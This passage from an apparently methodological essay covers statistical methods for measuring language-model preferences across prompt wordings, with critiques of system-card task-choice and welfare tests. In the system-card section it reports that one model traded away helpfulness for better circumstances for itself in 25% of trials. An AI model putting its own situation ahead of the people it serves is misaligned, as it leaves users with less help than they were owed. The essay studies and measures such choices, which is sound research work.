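Here c and b are the effects of content and position, as before, and o_ij is +1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. The new term, u_j, is the effect of wording j. The model is hierarchical because it treats the wordings as a sample from a population and estimates τ, which measures how much that population varies.

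The fit can separate wording effects from sampling error because sampling error has a predictable size. If every wording had the same 62% rate, the 20 observed percentages would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Their standard deviation in the example is about 21 points, and the fit attributes the excess to the wordings. With only 20 wordings, though, the fit gives a rough estimate of how much the rates vary between wordings. An estimated standard deviation of 20 points is compatible with a true value of 15 or 29 points.

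If position has no effect, setting c to 0.59 and τ to 1 reproduces the example's average of 62% and standard deviation of 0.20. In the middle wording the model chooses A 64% of the time, and in 95% of wordings the rate is between 20% and 93%. The model chooses A less than half the time when u_j is below −0.59, which happens in 28% of wordings.

Someone who thinks that models have preferences can fairly point out that a τ of 1 is a problem only for close choices. If c were 4, as it might be for a choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact, A would keep its majority in all but about three wordings in 100,000. τ is useful only alongside c, because whether a wording effect makes a comparison meaningless also depends on c.

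With many options, each needs its own wording effect:

log-odds of x over y in wording j = (v_x − v_y) + (d_xj − d_yj) + b × o_ij

The v's are values that hold in every wording, and the d's are shifts specific to one wording. If the v's have a standard deviation of 2 and the d's have a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the scores from any two wordings will have a correlation of 0.94. For most purposes, that is excellent evidence of a single ranking. But if two options are only 0.5 apart in value, their order will still reverse in 24% of wordings.

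### Which tasks does Claude choose?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains some of the largest published tests of what a model chooses to do. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) The choice tests appear in a chapter on whether the model may have interests that deserve moral weight. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and the blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the welfare assessment in the newer card "contained few surprises".

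In one test, Anthropic generated families of tasks that differed only in one characteristic, such as harmfulness or difficulty, and measured how often the model picked each task over a fixed set of reference tasks. In the other, the model chose between pairs of realistic tasks in a 50-round tournament, and Anthropic used the results to rate 3,640 tasks.

Mythos 5.1 avoided harmful tasks, as every earlier Claude model had, and its lowest-rated tasks involved harms such as sabotage and harassment. It also favored high-stakes tasks, tasks that call for invention rather than reproducing existing knowledge, and tasks that let it decide the outcome. Its highest-rated tasks included reasoning about AI alignment and urgent mathematical problems.

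The first test is good evidence for the preference interpretation. Varying one dimension at a time addresses the objection that the model is reacting to some other difference between the tasks. The effect of invention also rose steadily across the whole range. The result for harm is the largest effect that all the models share, but it is less informative because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that had learned only this would also pick the harmless task. Anthropic notes that a preference for inventive tasks is further from what it trains for, so that result needs a different explanation. The models may have been responding to longer or livelier descriptions of the more inventive tasks, which a researcher could check by rewriting the descriptions.

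The tournament needs more care. Anthropic used Elo ratings, which come from chess and are a Bradley–Terry model on another scale. If R_x and R_y are the ratings of two tasks, then

odds of choosing x over y = 10^((R_x − R_y) / 400)

A task rated 400 points above another should be chosen over it ten times out of eleven. As with the Thurstonian fit, the ratings form a single ranking even if the choices came from several different rankings. Anthropic doesn't report how well the ratings predict choices that weren't used to fit them.

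The individual ratings are probably also imprecise. If every task met one opponent per round, the tournament had 91,000 comparisons, or 1.4% of the possible pairs, and each task appeared in 50 of them. The standard error of a rating would then be at least 49 points. These errors average out in statements about hundreds of tasks, such as the one about harm. They matter more for the lists of the 20 highest-rated and 20 lowest-rated tasks, because a task can reach the top 20 out of 3,640 partly by luck. Ranking the tasks separately from the odd and even rounds would show how many make the same list in both rankings.

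The tasks seem well chosen for a claim about the work people give Claude. The page *Clio* describes an earlier version of the test, for Claude Mythos Preview, in which data on real usage informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks. A companion page, *Task Preferences*, lists helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty as the strongest predictors of choice in every model Anthropic tested. If a few attributes predict choices among thousands of tasks, a preference is a useful summary of those choices, though we would need to know how accurate the predictions are.

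The population of wordings is much less clear. In its section on the task tests, Anthropic doesn't give the wording of the question, how it handled the order of the options, or the number of refusals, so a reader can't estimate b or τ. Anthropic did test the effect of leading the model in interviews about the model's circumstances. The model's self-ratings averaged 0.69 points higher on a seven-point scale when interviewers led it in a positive direction than when they led it in a negative one. Comparing task choices when the question praises or disparages one of the tasks would show how easily the ranking changes.

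Another test in the card measured what the model would give up to change its own situation. It chose between a change that improved its circumstances, such as being able to end conversations, and one that made it more helpful or less harmful. Mythos 5.1 chose to improve its circumstances in 25% of the trades against helpfulness, and almost never when doing so would cause someone more than a brief annoyance. Its order of priorities had a rank agreement above 0.9 with those of two other recent Claude models, so the order is unlikely to be mostly noise. But if all the models answered the same prompts, a shared reaction to the wording would also produce agreement.

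Anthropic writes that the results could reflect the model's character, tone, awareness of being tested, welfare, or some mixture of these, and that it can't yet separate them.

### Twelve tasks, two formats

An independent experiment in 2026 tested some questions that the system cards leave open. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks. Ten were the five tasks that Claude Opus 4 liked most and the five it liked least, as listed in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". Each comparison used five templates. The models named a task but never had to do it.

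The experimenter collected answers in two formats. In one, the model replied in free text, and another model identified which task it had picked, if any. In the other, the software accepted only one of the listed options. A Bradley–Terry fit then gave each task a rating, with doing nothing set to zero.

Every rating had the same sign in both models and both formats, so a task that beat doing nothing in one case beat it in all of them. This supports a common ranking, but the test was easy because the ten tasks were the extremes of another model's ranking, with a poem and a water filter at one end and a lethal virus at the other. We would expect two models trained to refuse dangerous requests to agree about such extremes.

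The size of the ratings changed substantially with the format, and for some tasks the confidence intervals didn't overlap. This may only be a difference in scale. If the ratings were 2, 1 and −3 in one format and 1, 0.5 and −1.5 in the other, the ranking would be the same and the answers in the second format would just be noisier. A scale factor for each format would account for the difference. If no single factor made the two sets match, the format would have changed how the tasks compare. Plotting one set of ratings against the other and checking for a straight line through zero would distinguish these cases.

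In free text, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, which left wide intervals for those tasks. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about a pair of harmful tasks, refuses 90, and picks the first task eight times and the second twice. Reporting that it chose the first task 80% of the time would be misleading. The forced format produces an answer to all 100 questions, but how a model ranks a lethal virus against a nuclear meltdown may be weak evidence of what it does when it is free to decline.

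The experiment also offered sequences of two tasks, in the forced format only, to test whether ratings are additive. A sequence's rating correlated with the sum of its tasks' ratings. Stable values could explain this, but so could a simple rule of avoiding any sequence that contains a harmful task, because the harmful tasks have by far the lowest ratings. A better test would use only harmless tasks.

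Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. If doing nothing is worth zero and values add, two tasks that are each rated above doing nothing should also be rated above it together. This needn't be irrational, since someone can want one slice of cake but not two. But a researcher can't predict Haiku's choices about longer jobs by adding up its ratings of single tasks.

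### What do common claims amount to?

A claim can be worded more strongly than the experiment supports. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether five models act with consideration for other models, for instance by supporting one that expresses distress. They claim only "apparent" regard, because behaviour that looks considerate may have another cause. Claude Opus 4.8 showed more of it when helping required it to give up less and when the other model expressed more distress. A reader can use those conditions to predict what Opus 4.8 will do without settling whether it cares.

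The table applies the same approach to four common claims about language models. It covers experiments in which the experimenter varied the order of the options and got a statistically clear result.

| Claim | One noisy ranking | Choice with frames | Several rankings | Simulated speakers | Test that would license more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is risk averse" | A formula with a penalty for risk fits these choices | The penalty is positive in the wordings tested | The average answer is cautious, but some answers may follow a bolder ranking | These prompts bring out a cautious speaker | Use the fitted penalty to predict choices in new wordings, at new stakes, and after reasoning |
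| "It values X over Y" | X has a higher fitted score | X wins in a stated share of frames | The rankings that put X above Y have most of the weight | The usual speaker favors X | Rewrite the descriptions, allow "No preference", and compare prices and advice |
| "It holds these cultural values" | Its average answers are closest to one country's | They stay closest under other scales and layouts | Single answers may resemble different countries | The prompt brings out someone who answers like people there | Change the language and the persona, then predict answers to unseen questions |
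| "It prefers this task" | The task beats those with lower ratings | It does so in several wordings and formats | Most of the rankings place it high | The assistant character picks it when asked | Make the model carry out its choice, and see whether it switches when it can |

The published exchange rates between lives belong in the second row. They express a quantity as well as a ranking, so supporting them also requires having the model choose directly between numbers of lives.

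If the model is simulating a speaker, a prompt that brings out a bolder speaker should change several kinds of choice at once, as in the example with skydiving and insurance. The other frameworks give less reason to expect this.

### Running and reporting the experiment

An experimenter should write her wordings before collecting any answers, and preferably get some of them from people who don't know what she expects to find. She should separate wordings that leave the options unchanged from those that assign a role or set a mood, since a change of answer means something different in each group. If the standard deviation between wordings is 0.20, a margin of error of 5 points takes about 68 wordings with 50 samples each (3,400 calls) or 92 wordings with ten samples each (920 calls).

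The experimenter should present each wording equally often in both orders and draw new labels at random for every prompt, so that a model's preference for a letter isn't mistaken for a preference for an item. The experimenter should also record the order and labels used in each prompt.

The published data should have one row for each version of the prompt, with its exact text, the model version and date, the temperature, the reasoning setting, and the number of times the model gave each answer. Refusals and unreadable replies should have their own columns. Testing 20 wordings in two orders with one pair of labels would produce 40 rows. A reader who wants to estimate a different quantity could then calculate her own average, for instance by leaving out wordings her users would never send.

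An experimenter who tests her predictions on held-out data should hold out whole wordings. If she splits the answers at random, every wording will probably appear in both the fitting and the test data, and a model that fits only the peculiarities of each wording will seem to predict well. With 20 wordings, she can fit her model to 15, predict the other five, and repeat this until she has predicted each wording once. To make a claim about options she didn't test, she has to hold out options as well.

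She should then compare the ranking with other ways of predicting the choices. These should include the order-only rule and the separate distributions used for Models X and Y, as well as a mixture of rankings and a rule based only on features of the description, such as its length and how cheerful it sounds. She should compare their log loss on the held-out wordings and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole wordings instead of single answers. If the ranking doesn't beat the alternatives that ignore the outcomes by a margin she chose in advance, she can still publish the percentages for each prompt, but she shouldn't call them a preference.
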